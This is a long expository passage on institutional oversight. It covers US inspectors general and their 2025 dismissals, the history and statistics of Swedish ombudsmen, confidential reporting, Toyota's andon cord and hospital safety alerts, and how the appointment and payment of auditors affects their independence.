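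On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress beforehand. He dismissed them by identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Counts vary slightly, partly because one email went to a Treasury official who had never been inspector general. The White House called the dismissed inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and Trump said such firings were "a very common thing to do".

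Later removals more closely followed particular acts by inspectors. On 10 February the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had damaged oversight of $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid. Trump fired him the next day. On 23 May the acting inspector at the Education Department told Congress that the department was withholding documents and staff from an inquiry into its layoffs, and by 4 June she had lost the post. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* notes that a president may lawfully replace an acting inspector with another employee of an inspector's office. Pasternak counts 21 firings by early 2026.

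The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it in every case. The argument that Trump was removing poor performers is weaker still. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* notes that he kept Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for homeland security, although a panel of fellow inspectors found in 2024 that Cuffari had abused his authority.

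### The law broken, the inspectors still out

Eight of the inspectors sued. On 24 September 2025 the federal judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act, as CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reports. But she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that they had not shown irreparable harm because Trump could notify Congress and remove them again after 30 days. She put off their claim for back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to dismiss officials.

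The administration argued that the president may remove inspectors without cause and without waiting 30 days. It reasoned that inspectors, when they investigate, use part of the executive power that Article II of the Constitution gives the president, so he must be able to dismiss at once anyone he no longer trusts with it. Otherwise, it argued, voters would hold him responsible for an official he cannot control.

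The inspectors' side replies that the Act leaves the decision to the president and requires only notice and reasons. This requirement delays a removal but does not prevent it. Congress uses inspectors' findings when it writes laws and budgets, so it has a legitimate interest in knowing why an inspector was removed.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down by six votes to three the law that let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The case concerned a commissioner whom Trump had fired without cause. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the majority's principle that "the President may remove his subordinates at will". In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution's text and long practice allow Congress to limit the causes for removal.

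The decision strengthens the administration's position on inspectors general but does not settle the question, because the commissioners' law limited the reasons for removal, while the Inspector General Act limits only the procedure. A court could still decide that a required 30-day wait interferes with removal at will, or that it is a modest duty to inform Congress.

The inspectors' case resumed after the ruling. On 20 July 2026 Reyes told both sides to schedule a conference for late August and to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. By then neither side had appealed, and the inspectors had received no back pay.

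*Slaughter* did not end every challenge. In a later case, another federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled on 26 October 2026 that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired the prosecutor Maurene Comey. He rejected the argument that Article II gives the president unrestricted removal power, relying on earlier cases that let Congress regulate the removal of lower-ranking officers, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. He awarded her back pay up to the date she took another job. The ruling may not help the inspectors much, because the department said it would appeal and Comey's claim rested partly on civil service law.

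### Replacements, money and silence

By October 2025, more than three-quarters of the inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant. Six of the first eight people Trump appointed to these posts had held political or policy jobs in his administrations, according to a count that Pasternak cites. The new inspector general at Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the secretary until July 2025, the month before she took the post. A doctor with a complaint like Foote's would have reason to hesitate before taking it to someone with that background, even though such a person may be a fair inspector.

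At the start of October 2025 the White House budget office also withheld funds that Congress had approved for the inspectors' council. The council furloughed 25 employees, and its website of published reports went offline, as did more than two dozen inspectors' sites, some of which took anonymous complaints. A spokesperson for the budget office said inspectors had become "corrupt, partisan", and in some cases had lied to the public, but offered no evidence. After senior Republican senators objected, the office released some of the money, and the council was able to publish its annual report in February 2026. Staffing in the inspectors' offices still fell by about 12 percent between 2024 and 2026, and by 30 percent at the Treasury.

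These losses barely show in the official counts. Inspectors issued 1,999 audits, inspections and evaluations in the 2025 fiscal year, two percent fewer than the year before. But most of their work is routine, as Mark Greenblatt, one of the dismissed inspectors, told Pasternak. He worried about the small share that concerns senior officials. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that few inspectors had published investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months. That is weak evidence on its own, since investigations are slow, and the tax inspector did publish critical reports on firings at the Internal Revenue Service. Still, anyone judging such an office should count its inquiries into senior people separately from its routine audits, because fear will reduce those inquiries long before it reduces the audits.

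Refusals of access are easier to see. In March 2026 Cuffari, the inspector Trump had kept, wrote to Congress that the Department of Homeland Security had denied or revoked his office's access to at least eight databases. He wrote that one refusal was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. A month earlier the department's top lawyer had asked him for a list of open inquiries and suggested that the secretary could shut them down. Cuffari could not make the department restore his access, but he could report the refusals to Congress without its permission.

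## Taking complaints from below: ombudsmen and confidential reporting

The Phoenix inquiry began with a doctor's complaint. People who meet a problem every day can report things that no inspector would think to look for, but they have to dare to speak up and believe that someone will act. An *ombudsman* is an official who takes such complaints, from citizens about the state or from employees about their organization. The word is Swedish for "representative", and the first ombudsman represented a king.

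### From the king's prosecutor to parliament's

Charles XII of Sweden left Stockholm in 1700 to fight and never returned. By 1713 he was in Turkey and his administration at home was in disarray, according to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*. He therefore created a Supreme Ombudsman to make sure judges and officials obeyed the law and to prosecute those who did not. At first the office resembled the envoys of earlier kings. It could not take complaints from private individuals until 1739, according to *El rey Carlos XII de Suecia crea la primera institución de ombudsman* (2023), from Mexico's human rights commission (CNDH).

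The office became the Chancellor of Justice in 1719, and control of it shifted with the balance of power between crown and parliament. *The Original Recipe* (Axberger, 2009), written by a Swedish ombudsman, describes how parliament took it over when the monarchy was weak. After a coup removed the king in 1809, a new constitution returned the Chancellor to the crown and let parliament elect its own Justice Ombudsman, or JO.

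Both men were prosecutors with much the same duties, but the king's man had little reason to pursue an official who broke the law on the king's orders, whereas parliament's ombudsman, the JO, was free to prosecute him. The king was immune, but a high official had to countersign each of his decisions, and the JO could take that official to court for countersigning an unconstitutional one. The king also could not dismiss the JO or keep his findings private. In practice, this control over the king was never very vigorous. Axberger notes that the first JO, Lars August Mannerheim, acted more as a moderator between king and people.

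A complaints office that answers only to the leader is no help to people whose complaint is about her. Sweden has kept both a Chancellor of Justice, who answers to the government, and a Parliamentary Ombudsman, who answers to parliament.

### What happens to a complaint

Anyone may complain to Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman (JO), including prisoners and non-citizens. According to Sivilombudet's *Årsmelding 2025* (2025), Norway's ombudsman normally takes a case only after the authority has finished with it, which gives the authority a chance to correct its own mistake.

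One of Sweden's four ombudsmen then decides whether to investigate. Parliament elects the ombudsmen but does not tell them what to examine. JO's *Året i korthet* (2026) explains that an ombudsman who declines to investigate gives no reasons in the individual case. This saves time, but the complainant cannot tell whether the complaint was weak or the office was too busy to pursue it.

If the ombudsman investigates, the authority can answer the accusation. The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Instrument of Government* requires officials and courts to provide the information the ombudsman asks for, and lets the ombudsman read their files. The ombudsmen can also open inquiries on their own initiative and inspect offices, where they talk to managers and staff and read case files. This lets them reach people who would never write to them. Half of the 36 inspections in 2025 were of places that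 hold people against their will.

An ombudsman cannot overturn a decision. The usual penalty is published criticism, though the ombudsman can also prosecute. Nineteenth-century ombudsmen prosecuted eagerly, but later ones began to publicly criticize officials who admitted a fault instead of prosecuting them. There were two prosecutions in 2025.

Erik Nymansson, the chief ombudsman, told parliament's constitutional committee in March 2026 that an ombudsman's criticism vindicates the complainant and shows other authorities how to behave. He was convinced that authorities try to follow it, according to the hearing record in Konstitutionsutskottet's *Justitieombudsmännens ämbetsberättelse*. Some of his office's cases are less reassuring. In one, staff at a migration detention centre in Mölndal left a detainee locked in a visiting room overnight, for about 14 hours, even though ombudsmen had pointed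 out weak routines at the centre after inspections in January 2023 and February 2024.

### The Swedish figures

Complaints mattered little at first. The JO received about 8,000 in the office's first century, roughly as many as now arrive in six months.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | About 11,700 | 15,429 |
| Cases closed | 11,481 | 15,187 |
| Cases sent to the authority for an answer | 390 | 488 |
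| Decisions in such cases | 401 | 484 |
| Average time to decide them | 346 days | 306 days |

More than 99 percent of the new cases began with a complaint, according to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Nymansson said that a full inquiry often leads to criticism and that decisions containing criticism rose by 20 percent in 2025. Even if all 484 decisions had contained criticism, they would have made up only about three percent of the cases closed. In Finland, about 14 percent of complaints and own-initiative cases led to some action by the ombudsman, according to Grundlagsutskottet, the Finnish parliament's constitutional law committee. But "action" may include milder steps than a Swedish criticism, so the figures are not directly comparable.

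A low rate of investigation is tolerable for an office whose main purpose is to clarify the law for thousands of authorities. It would probably ruin a company's hotline, because employees would soon learn that 97 of every 100 reports led to nothing they could see.

### How the office spread

Finland adopted the office in 1919, and Denmark became the third country to do so in 1955, according to nordics.info. The Danish version was easier to copy, partly because its ombudsman did not supervise judges. New Zealand followed in 1962. Britain created its office in 1967 and made people send complaints through a member of parliament. This kept the number of complaints down but put a politician between the complainant and the ombudsman. About 140 countries now have ombudsmen of some kind, by JO's count.

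### Ombuds offices inside organizations

Many universities and companies have an *organizational ombuds office*, which works differently from a parliamentary one. The International Ombuds Association, the main professional body, bases its standards on four principles. *Independence* means the ombuds is outside the ordinary line of management and has access to the organization's most senior leaders. *Impartiality* means she takes neither the employee's side nor the manager's. *Informality* means she listens, explains the options and may mediate, but does not conduct formal investigations or decide who is right. *Confidentiality* means she does not reveal who came to her unless that person agrees or someone is in imminent danger of serious harm.

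An employee who is unwilling to complain to a leader directly may still talk to an ombuds. The ombuds can tell the leader about patterns but usually can't identify the people involved. Suppose three of the 12 people in a laboratory tell her that their manager takes credit for their work. She can safely tell the director that several researchers are worried about credit. If she names the laboratory, the manager can narrow the possible complainants to 12 people, and if she describes one of the incidents, he may be able to tell who reported it.

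The ombuds has to withhold some details until enough people have come forward. If she names a unit only after five people from it have raised the same problem, and two a year do so, the leader waits two and a half years to learn which unit it is. Combining reports from several units lets her warn the leader sooner but hides where the problem is. She can also ask her visitors for permission to say more, or help one of them make a formal complaint. The leader can check the matter without appearing to accuse any one manager, for example by reviewing how every laboratory decides whose names go on a paper.

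A court may not honor an ombudsman's promise of confidentiality. In 1997 a former employee of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas wanted to use conversations with the company's ombudsman in his lawsuit, and an American appeals court refused to recognize a legal privilege for them. Many offices therefore keep no records that identify anyone, which protects visitors but makes it hard to show whether the office does any good.

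### Do internal reports prevent lawsuits?

There is better evidence on whistleblowing systems, such as hotlines and web forms, through which employees make formal reports that the company can investigate. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses more than a million reports from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems for other companies. It compares the later government fines and lawsuits of American listed companies that received many reports with those of companies that received few, adjusting for differences such as size.

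Companies with more internal reports later had fewer fines and lawsuits and paid less for them. Welch estimated that a company whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not extreme difference, had about seven percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20 percent less in settlements over three years.

This correlation does not come from an experiment. Well-run companies may both encourage people to speak up and break fewer laws, so good management, rather than the reports, may explain why they face fewer lawsuits. Employees who can complain internally may also be less likely to sue even if the misconduct continues. Every company in the data already had a reporting system, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about companies without one.

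The result still counts against a common fear among managers, that a large number of reports mainly means a company has a lot of misconduct. If that were true, the companies with the most reports should have had more legal trouble afterwards.

### Reading the number of complaints

The number of complaints depends on how many problems there are and what share of them people report.

| | Factory A | Factory B |
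|---|---|---|
| Serious problems in a year | 100 | 40 |
| Share that someone reports | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| Reports that reach the leader | 5 | 20 |

Factory B looks four times as bad as factory A in the reports, but A has two and a half times as many problems. A leader who reprimands B's manager for the 20 reports will teach both managers to discourage complaints.

Few complaints can also mean that people have given up on complaining. *Ombudsman publishes 2025 Year Report* (Ombudsman of Sint Maarten, 2026) describes a "suppression effect" in which citizens stay silent during political upheaval because complaining seems futile.

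Ombudsmen tend to read a rise in complaints as a sign of trust, an explanation that reflects well on their offices. Nymansson cautiously did so in Sweden, and the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsperson Dr. iur. Karina Palkova's Annual Report 2025 is Now Available* (2026) says the same of a rise of nearly 30 percent in Latvia. Complaints to Denmark's ombudsman also rose in 2025, from about 6,000 to 7,100, according to Folketingets Ombudsmand, and those to the EU's ombudsman rose by 54 percent. So many offices are unlikely to have earned that much new trust in the same year. The European Ombudsman (2026) attributes part of its increase to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help.

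Nymansson read the numbers differently for the ordinary courts, where a rise of about 40 percent in complaints worried him. About 40 percent of the roughly 700 complaints were easy to discount because they came from people who disliked a judgment, which he does not review. But many of the others concerned delays, and a separate source made those more credible. More than a third of the district judge posts the courts advertised in 2025 went unfilled, compared with six percent five years earlier.

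A company leader can do something similar with an anonymous survey that asks employees whether they saw misconduct in the past year and whether they reported it. If 30 percent of factory A's workers saw something and almost none reported it, the factory's low count of reports is bad news. Frightened people may not trust the survey either, so the leader can also look at who reports and how. People are probably holding back at a site where most reports are anonymous, or where all of them concern junior staff. Some increase in reports after the leader visibly fixes a problem is a good sign.

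### Protecting the people who complain

In one Swedish case, a head teacher reproached a teacher for talking to the schools inspectorate. The ombudsman took this especially seriously because it could make other employees afraid to approach an inspector. JO's *Offentlighet och sekretess samt yttrande- och tryckfrihet* (2026) describes another case, in which a woman asked a municipality for the CVs of the social workers in a unit where she had once worked. Officials contacted her and asked why she wanted them, although Swedish law forbids such questions.

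Complaints offices can also expose people through carelessness. In 2024 JO criticized a municipal board for publishing material from a whistleblower inquiry without considering carefully enough how to protect the identities of those involved. One of the two prosecutions in 2025 concerned a leak of secret information from another whistleblower inquiry.

Leaders themselves may try to unmask a complainant. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of the bank Barclays, asked its security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticizing a man he had helped to recruit, but they failed. Staley said he had considered the letter an unfair personal attack, and British regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018. Even if he was right about the letter, the search gave any employee who read about it a reason not to send a complaint.

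Since the leader may be tempted in this way, she should not have access to the names. The office that holds them can also watch for quieter forms of retaliation by comparing reporters' pay, shifts and appraisals with those of similar colleagues six and twelve months later. It cannot do this for people who report anonymously, and it can question them only if the system lets them exchange messages without giving a name. Under a 2019 EU directive, if a worker shows in court that he reported wrongdoing and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons.

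### False accusations

Some people use complaints to damage a rival or to delay their own dismissal. Axberger points out that an ombudsman has a duty to defend officials against unfounded complaints. The basic protection is the Swedish practice of letting the authority answer before the ombudsman criticizes it. The investigator should also ask for evidence that someone else can confirm. The number of complaints against one person proves little by itself, because a single enemy can file many.

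Punishing every report that turns out to be wrong would silence honest people too, since an employee rarely knows all the facts. The EU directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported and requires penalties for those who knowingly report falsehoods. That seems the right rule, provided that the managers accused in a complaint do not decide whether it was malicious. Staff in Swedish prisons report attempts by inmates to pressure or manipulate them. Katarina Påhlsson, one of the country's ombudsmen, found that staff had sometimes reported prisoners who were only expressing discontent or trying to assert their rights.

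## Letting frontline workers stop the work: the andon cord

A complaints office may take months to reach a decision, but an assembly-line worker who notices a loose seat belt has about a minute before the car moves to the next station. Toyota therefore lets workers call for help immediately by pulling the *andon cord* (*andon* is Japanese for "lantern"), a rope above the line, now often a button, that lights up a display board. If the help doesn't solve the problem, the line stops.

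The principle behind the andon cord predates Toyota's cars. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, developed a power loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke, instead of weaving faulty cloth. Toyota calls this *jidoka*, or "automation with a human touch". The cord lets workers stop the work in the same way when they see a problem.

### How the fixed-position stop works

Suppose a worker finds that a bolt will not tighten and pulls the cord. A lamp with her station's number lights up on the board, and her team leader hurries over to help. The line keeps moving towards the next *fixed position*, the point at which one complete job ends. If they solve the problem before the line gets there, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. If the problem remains, the line stops at the fixed position. According to Gemba Academy, it also stops there if the leader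 does not come in time.

The leader usually has 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. Waiting for the fixed position also lets the other workers finish a step. Stopping the line at once would interrupt them, and they might make new mistakes. Only one segment of the line stops, and small stocks of cars between segments, at most about ten minutes' worth, keep the other segments running for a while.

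### A report that nobody has summarized

Managers also learn from each pull where and when something went wrong, before anyone has decided whether to mention it. A weekly quality report might reduce 40 pulls at one station to "minor fitting issues, resolved", but a plant director who can see the pulls knows which station to inspect. Toyota's British factory installed a system that stores its andon data so that managers can spot problems building up, according to *Andon Solution Delivers Better Decision Making at Toyota*, an account by the system's supplier, Rockwell Automation.

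The cord has little independence as a verification channel, though, because the worker's own team leader usually answers it and the lamp lets everyone see who called. A worker can use it to report a missing part, a worn tool or an impossible pace, but is unlikely to use it to report the team leader. Executives above the plant also need access to the original log, because a plant manager's summary can leave out or play down pulls.

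The cord also won't catch a faulty design, because workers can fit a badly designed part perfectly. In early 2010 Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, halted production of eight models at five North American plants because their accelerator pedals could stick, but customers were already driving the cars. The Systems Thinker quotes him as writing that he had "pulled the andon cord for our company".

### One shift in numbers

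Toyota's factory in Georgetown, Kentucky, used to state on its website that workers pulled the cord about 5,000 times a day. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, gives the factory's output as 2,000 vehicles a day, with 55 seconds for each job. Those figures would fit two assembly lines running two shifts of about 7.6 hours each. Workers on each line would then build 500 vehicles per shift and pull the cord 1,250 times, an average of once every 22 seconds.

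The rest of the calculation depends on assumptions.

| One line, one shift | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles built | 500 | Worked out from Toyota's figures |
| Pulls | 1,250 | Worked out from Toyota's figures |
| Pulls that stop a segment | 25 | Assumption: 2 percent |
| Time lost to stops | 25 minutes | Assumption: one minute each |
| Team leaders' time | 625 minutes | Assumption: 30 seconds per pull |
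| Defects that would have gone on to later stations | 250 | Assumption: 20 percent of pulls |

The 2 percent is a guess, but stops seem to be rare. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a Japanese factory where workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but the visitors saw the line stop only once.

If each stop leaves 100 people idle, the 25 minutes of stops lose 2,500 minutes of labour. Adding the team leaders' time makes 3,125 minutes, or 12.5 minutes for each defect caught. The cord therefore saves labour overall if repairing a defect later would take more than 12.5 minutes on average. This seems likely for a loose bolt that ends up under a seat and a carpet, but less likely for a scratch. The stops would also reduce output by at most 27 vehicles, and by fewer if the stocks between segments kept the rest of the line going.

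The calculation leaves out defects that would have gone unnoticed until the customer found them. It also treats each defect as separate, although a badly adjusted tool can spoil 65 vehicles an hour until someone notices.

### Two thousand pulls against two

Workers at Georgetown pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. These figures, the best-known evidence on the cord, come from a 2007 BBC article, "The triumph of lean production", quoted in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007).

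The BBC's figure for Toyota is hard to reconcile with 5,000 pulls a day, which would make 25,000 in a five-day week. The two numbers may come from different years, or one may cover only part of the factory. Plant size explains little of the gap between Toyota and Ford. Georgetown had more than 7,000 workers, according to Industry Today's *Power to the People*, and the Dearborn plant had 3,600 when *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (LaReau, 2025) described it. With those headcounts, even the lower Toyota figure works out to about 500 times as many pulls per worker as Ford's.

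Ford's workers must have met more than two problems a week. The BBC attributed their silence to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker told Lean Blog that this was accurate but incomplete. Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and had created team leaders who were free to answer calls. Its finance department then compared Dearborn with the Kentucky Truck factory, which built the same trucks without such leaders, and warned that it would abolish the role unless the leaders proved their value. Liker believes the approach would have worked in time but acknowledges that he cannot prove it.

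The finance department's question was reasonable, but the comparison was likely to favour the cheaper factory, because a team leader's salary shows up in the accounts immediately, while the repairs and warranty claims he prevents are much harder to see. *Ford Ripped for Pickup Quality* (24/7 Wall St., 2023) reports that the manager of Kentucky Truck said he had stopped production for as long as three days to deal with quality problems.

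It is unclear whether Ford's workers later became more willing to speak up. In Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), former employees said that the culture improved under Alan Mulally, chief executive from 2006 to 2014, and then slipped back. But nearly all of them had left Ford between 2003 and 2008.

### What happened when GM tried to copy it

In 1984 General Motors (GM) and Toyota opened a joint factory, NUMMI, in Fremont, California, on a site GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota ran it, but most of the workers had been GM employees there and had learned never to stop the line. *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, compares NUMMI with two other factories in 1987.

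| Factory | Hours of assembly work per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham | 31 | 135 |
| NUMMI, Fremont | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 16 | 45 |

So largely the same workforce could match Toyota's quality under different management. Nobody can say how much the cord contributed, because Toyota also changed the training, teams, suppliers and promises about job security. According to Cusumano's *Manufacturing Innovation*, Toyota had overtaken American carmakers in productivity by the 1960s, so its advantage did not depend on one device.

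GM found NUMMI hard to copy. Liker told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that a senior executive had ordered a manager to photograph every inch of the factory and make a GM plant look the same. Photographs could not show how a supervisor responded when someone pulled the cord.

Putting a NUMMI-trained manager in charge seems to have worked better. Mark Graban was an engineer at GM's engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, in the mid-1990s. In *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message*, on his Lean Blog, he recalls a worker who wanted to stop the line for quality checks, but whose managers told him to keep it running. A new manager who had trained at NUMMI then told 800 employees that the era of blaming workers was over. Within a few years the plant rose from among the worst to the top quarter. This is only Graban's recollection, and he doubts that such gains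 last once the manager behind them leaves.

### Safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, adapted the cord in 2002 after its executives watched Toyota's workers in Japan. According to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, most of the hospital's employees then believed they would be punished or lose their jobs if they reported their own mistakes. Under the new system, anyone who saw a danger to a patient could call a *patient safety alert*, and an executive had to drop other work and respond.

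At first only significant events qualified, and staff and executives spent a lot of time arguing about what was significant. In February 2005 the hospital began accepting every safety concern and sorting the alerts by severity. About 1 percent are red, 8 percent orange and the rest yellow. According to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009), the hospital had to resolve red alerts within 24 hours, orange ones within 72 hours and yellow ones within a week. Most alerts therefore work more like a fast complaints system than an andon cord.

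Staff could also stop the work. One nurse refused to start a patient's chemotherapy because the doctor had not ordered two required tests. The chief of cancer services backed her, and when the doctor phoned to berate her, the hospital took him off duty while it investigated. Word spread quickly, and executives thanked the nurse personally.

Mary McClinton's death in November 2004 shows that staff can have this authority and still stay silent. During a procedure for a brain aneurysm, a technician working with bowls of three different clear liquids filled a syringe with antiseptic instead of dye. The radiologist injected it, and McClinton died 19 days later. Other staff had seen this arrangement before and wondered whether it was safe, but nobody had called an alert. They may have felt that a vague doubt about an everyday arrangement was not enough reason to interrupt.

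Staff called alerts more often over time. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports the 50,000th alert in September 2014, or about 350 a month since the start. By the end of that year the average was 879, apparently per month, or about two a year for each of the hospital's roughly 5,000 employees. The institute also reports that liability claims fell by 74 percent between May 2005 and May 2015. It is the hospital's own training arm and gives no comparison with other hospitals. The hospital had begun apologizing promptly and paying for the harm it caused, which could have reduced claims even if mistakes had not become rarer.

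Even a hospital whose staff raise hundreds of alerts a month needs outside inspections. In May 2016 Joint Commission inspectors arrived unannounced at Virginia Mason and found 29 areas in which it fell short, according to the Associated Press's *Virginia Mason denied full accreditation after inspection* (2016). One was the labelling of medicines and solutions, where an earlier failure had contributed to McClinton's death. The hospital attributed most of the problems to its dialysis unit and regained full accreditation within months, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

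### The Deepwater Horizon

Oil companies often give workers *stop-work authority*, the formal right to halt any job they consider unsafe. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had this authority on 20 April 2010, when BP's well blew out and the explosion killed 11 people.

A few weeks earlier the rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned a confidential survey of the crew, which covered at least 40 people, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2010). Many workers said they feared reprisals if they reported mistakes or other problems, according to the New York Times report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*. Transocean's managers could therefore have learned that the right to stop work was weaker than their policy suggested.

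Nobody may have stopped the job mainly because the crew and BP's supervisors thought the well was sealed, rather than because they were afraid. Hours before the explosion, they tested the cement that was meant to seal it. After they released the pressure in the drill pipe, it should have stayed at zero, but it kept rising. A presidential commission found that they accepted a mistaken explanation and decided the well had passed. According to gCaptain, a White House investigation found that Transocean had also failed to pass on the lessons of a similar near miss in the North Sea.

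A car worker can usually tell whether a bolt is tight, but the rig's crew had to interpret an ambiguous reading while the job was weeks behind schedule. For such cases, leaders should decide beforehand which readings will stop the work and who outside the crew must agree before it restarts. That way, nobody has to persuade a supervisor to stop the work.

### What makes the authority real

Workers who pull the cord need someone to answer quickly. If 20 team leaders shared the 1,250 pulls in the earlier example, each would get a call about every seven minutes. At 30 seconds a call, each would be busy answering 7 percent of the time, so few workers would have to wait. But a leader who is filling in for an absent worker can't come at all. In 2019 an employee of Hino, a truck maker that Toyota controlled, wrote in an anonymous review that team leaders there were usually covering a station. An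 organization that lets AI agents halt and ask for instructions will also need people who are free to answer.

Lean Blog describes a hospital that sent its "stop the line" calls to an email inbox or a phone that sometimes went to voicemail. Liker and Meier advise companies to introduce the cord only once people are ready to respond and the process is stable enough that calls won't overwhelm them.

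Workers also have to be able to pull the cord without suffering for it. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* points out that a worker who pulls the cord draws immediate attention, while one who lets a defect pass usually suffers nothing. According to IT Revolution, team leaders at Toyota thanked whoever had pulled it. Thanks matter most after a false alarm, because a worker scolded for one will hesitate the next time, when the problem may be real.

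### How failure shows

Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's system, said that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad. A leader can tell which by tracking the share of vehicles that reach the end of the line without needing repairs. If workers pull the cord less often and that share rises, the work is probably improving, but if the share falls too, workers are letting defects through. In 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, said the share at a Michigan truck factory was not good, and described having to stop the main plant to clear the backlog of repairs.

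Leaders can test whether workers stay silent about defects by slipping a few harmless but obviously wrong parts into the supply and counting how many workers pull the cord. Someone has to retrieve any parts that get through.

Team leaders under pressure to avoid stops may also cancel a signal without fixing the defect. The log then looks excellent because it shows many pulls and almost no stops. Inspectors at the end of the line can expose this by matching the defects they find to earlier signals. If team leaders cleared 250 defects in a shift and inspectors find 60 of them still there, about a quarter of the repairs never happened or did not work. Repeated pulls at one station for the same fault suggest a milder problem, in which people fix each car but not the cause of the fault.

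Punishment is harder to find in the log because it may be a worse shift or a remark in front of colleagues. Managers can look for workers who pulled the cord regularly and then suddenly stopped, and ask them what happened the last time they pulled it.

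## Choosing, paying and rotating the checkers

Every checker depends on somebody. A factory worker who pulls the andon cord to flag a problem, for example, depends on the team leader to respond. Calling an office independent does little to change this, but a leader can decide whom the checkers depend on and for what.

### Seven things a leader can set

The first question is who appoints the checker. Soviet party committees in effect chose the control commissions that were supposed to watch them, and the commissions rarely challenged them.

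A checker that depends on fees from the office it checks has to weigh each finding against the risk of losing next year's fee. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for non-audit work.

*Who can dismiss the checker* is a separate matter, since people can sometimes get rid of a checker they neither chose nor paid. In early 2001, months before its bankruptcy that December, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's business. Enron could not fire Bass itself, but it could replace Andersen as its auditor.

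*Career prospects* can undo the other arrangements for keeping checkers independent. China's central government selected and paid the firms that monitored city air, but the cities could still offer those firms other contracts.

A checker can find much more if it gathers its own facts. The inspectors in Phoenix exposed the false waiting times because they worked from patients' records. With only the hospital's summary figures, they could have checked little more than the arithmetic.

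The leader also decides *whom the checker may tell* (only the leader, or outsiders too) and *whether anyone checks the checker*, for example by repeating some of the work.

| Channel | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Where careers lead | Source of facts | Whom they tell | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne's missi | Emperor | Own wealth, local hospitality | Emperor | Back to their lands and churches | Hearings on circuit | Emperor | The other missus |
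| Ming touring censors | Emperor | Court | Emperor | Promotion at court | Accounts, granaries, prisons | Emperor | Other censors |
| Writers of palace memorials | Emperor | Court | Emperor | Promotion by the emperor | Their own posts | Emperor | Colleagues' memorials |
| Montgomery's liaison officers | Montgomery | Army | Montgomery | Mostly civilian life | Visits to the front | Montgomery and the local commander | Montgomery, by questioning |
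| Soviet plenipotentiaries | Moscow | Moscow | Moscow | Party posts | Complaints, inquiries | Moscow, and later local leaders | Head of the commission |
| US inspectors general | President or agency head | Congress, through the budget | President or agency head | No set path | Agency records | Agency head and Congress | Fellow inspectors |
| Swedish ombudsmen | Parliament | Parliament | Parliament | Often the courts | Complaints, files, inspections | The public | A parliamentary committee |
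| China's air-monitoring firms | Central government | Central government | Central government | More contracts from cities | Monitoring stations | Central government | Satellite readings, in later research |

The missi, censors, memorial writers, liaison officers and plenipotentiaries all worked for a leader who could appoint and dismiss them and decide what to do with their reports. This gave them some protection from governors and generals, but none from the leader.

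### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, under a system the state's High Court created in 1996. Auditors visited each plant three times a year and sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

As safeguards, the court had limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to bar auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

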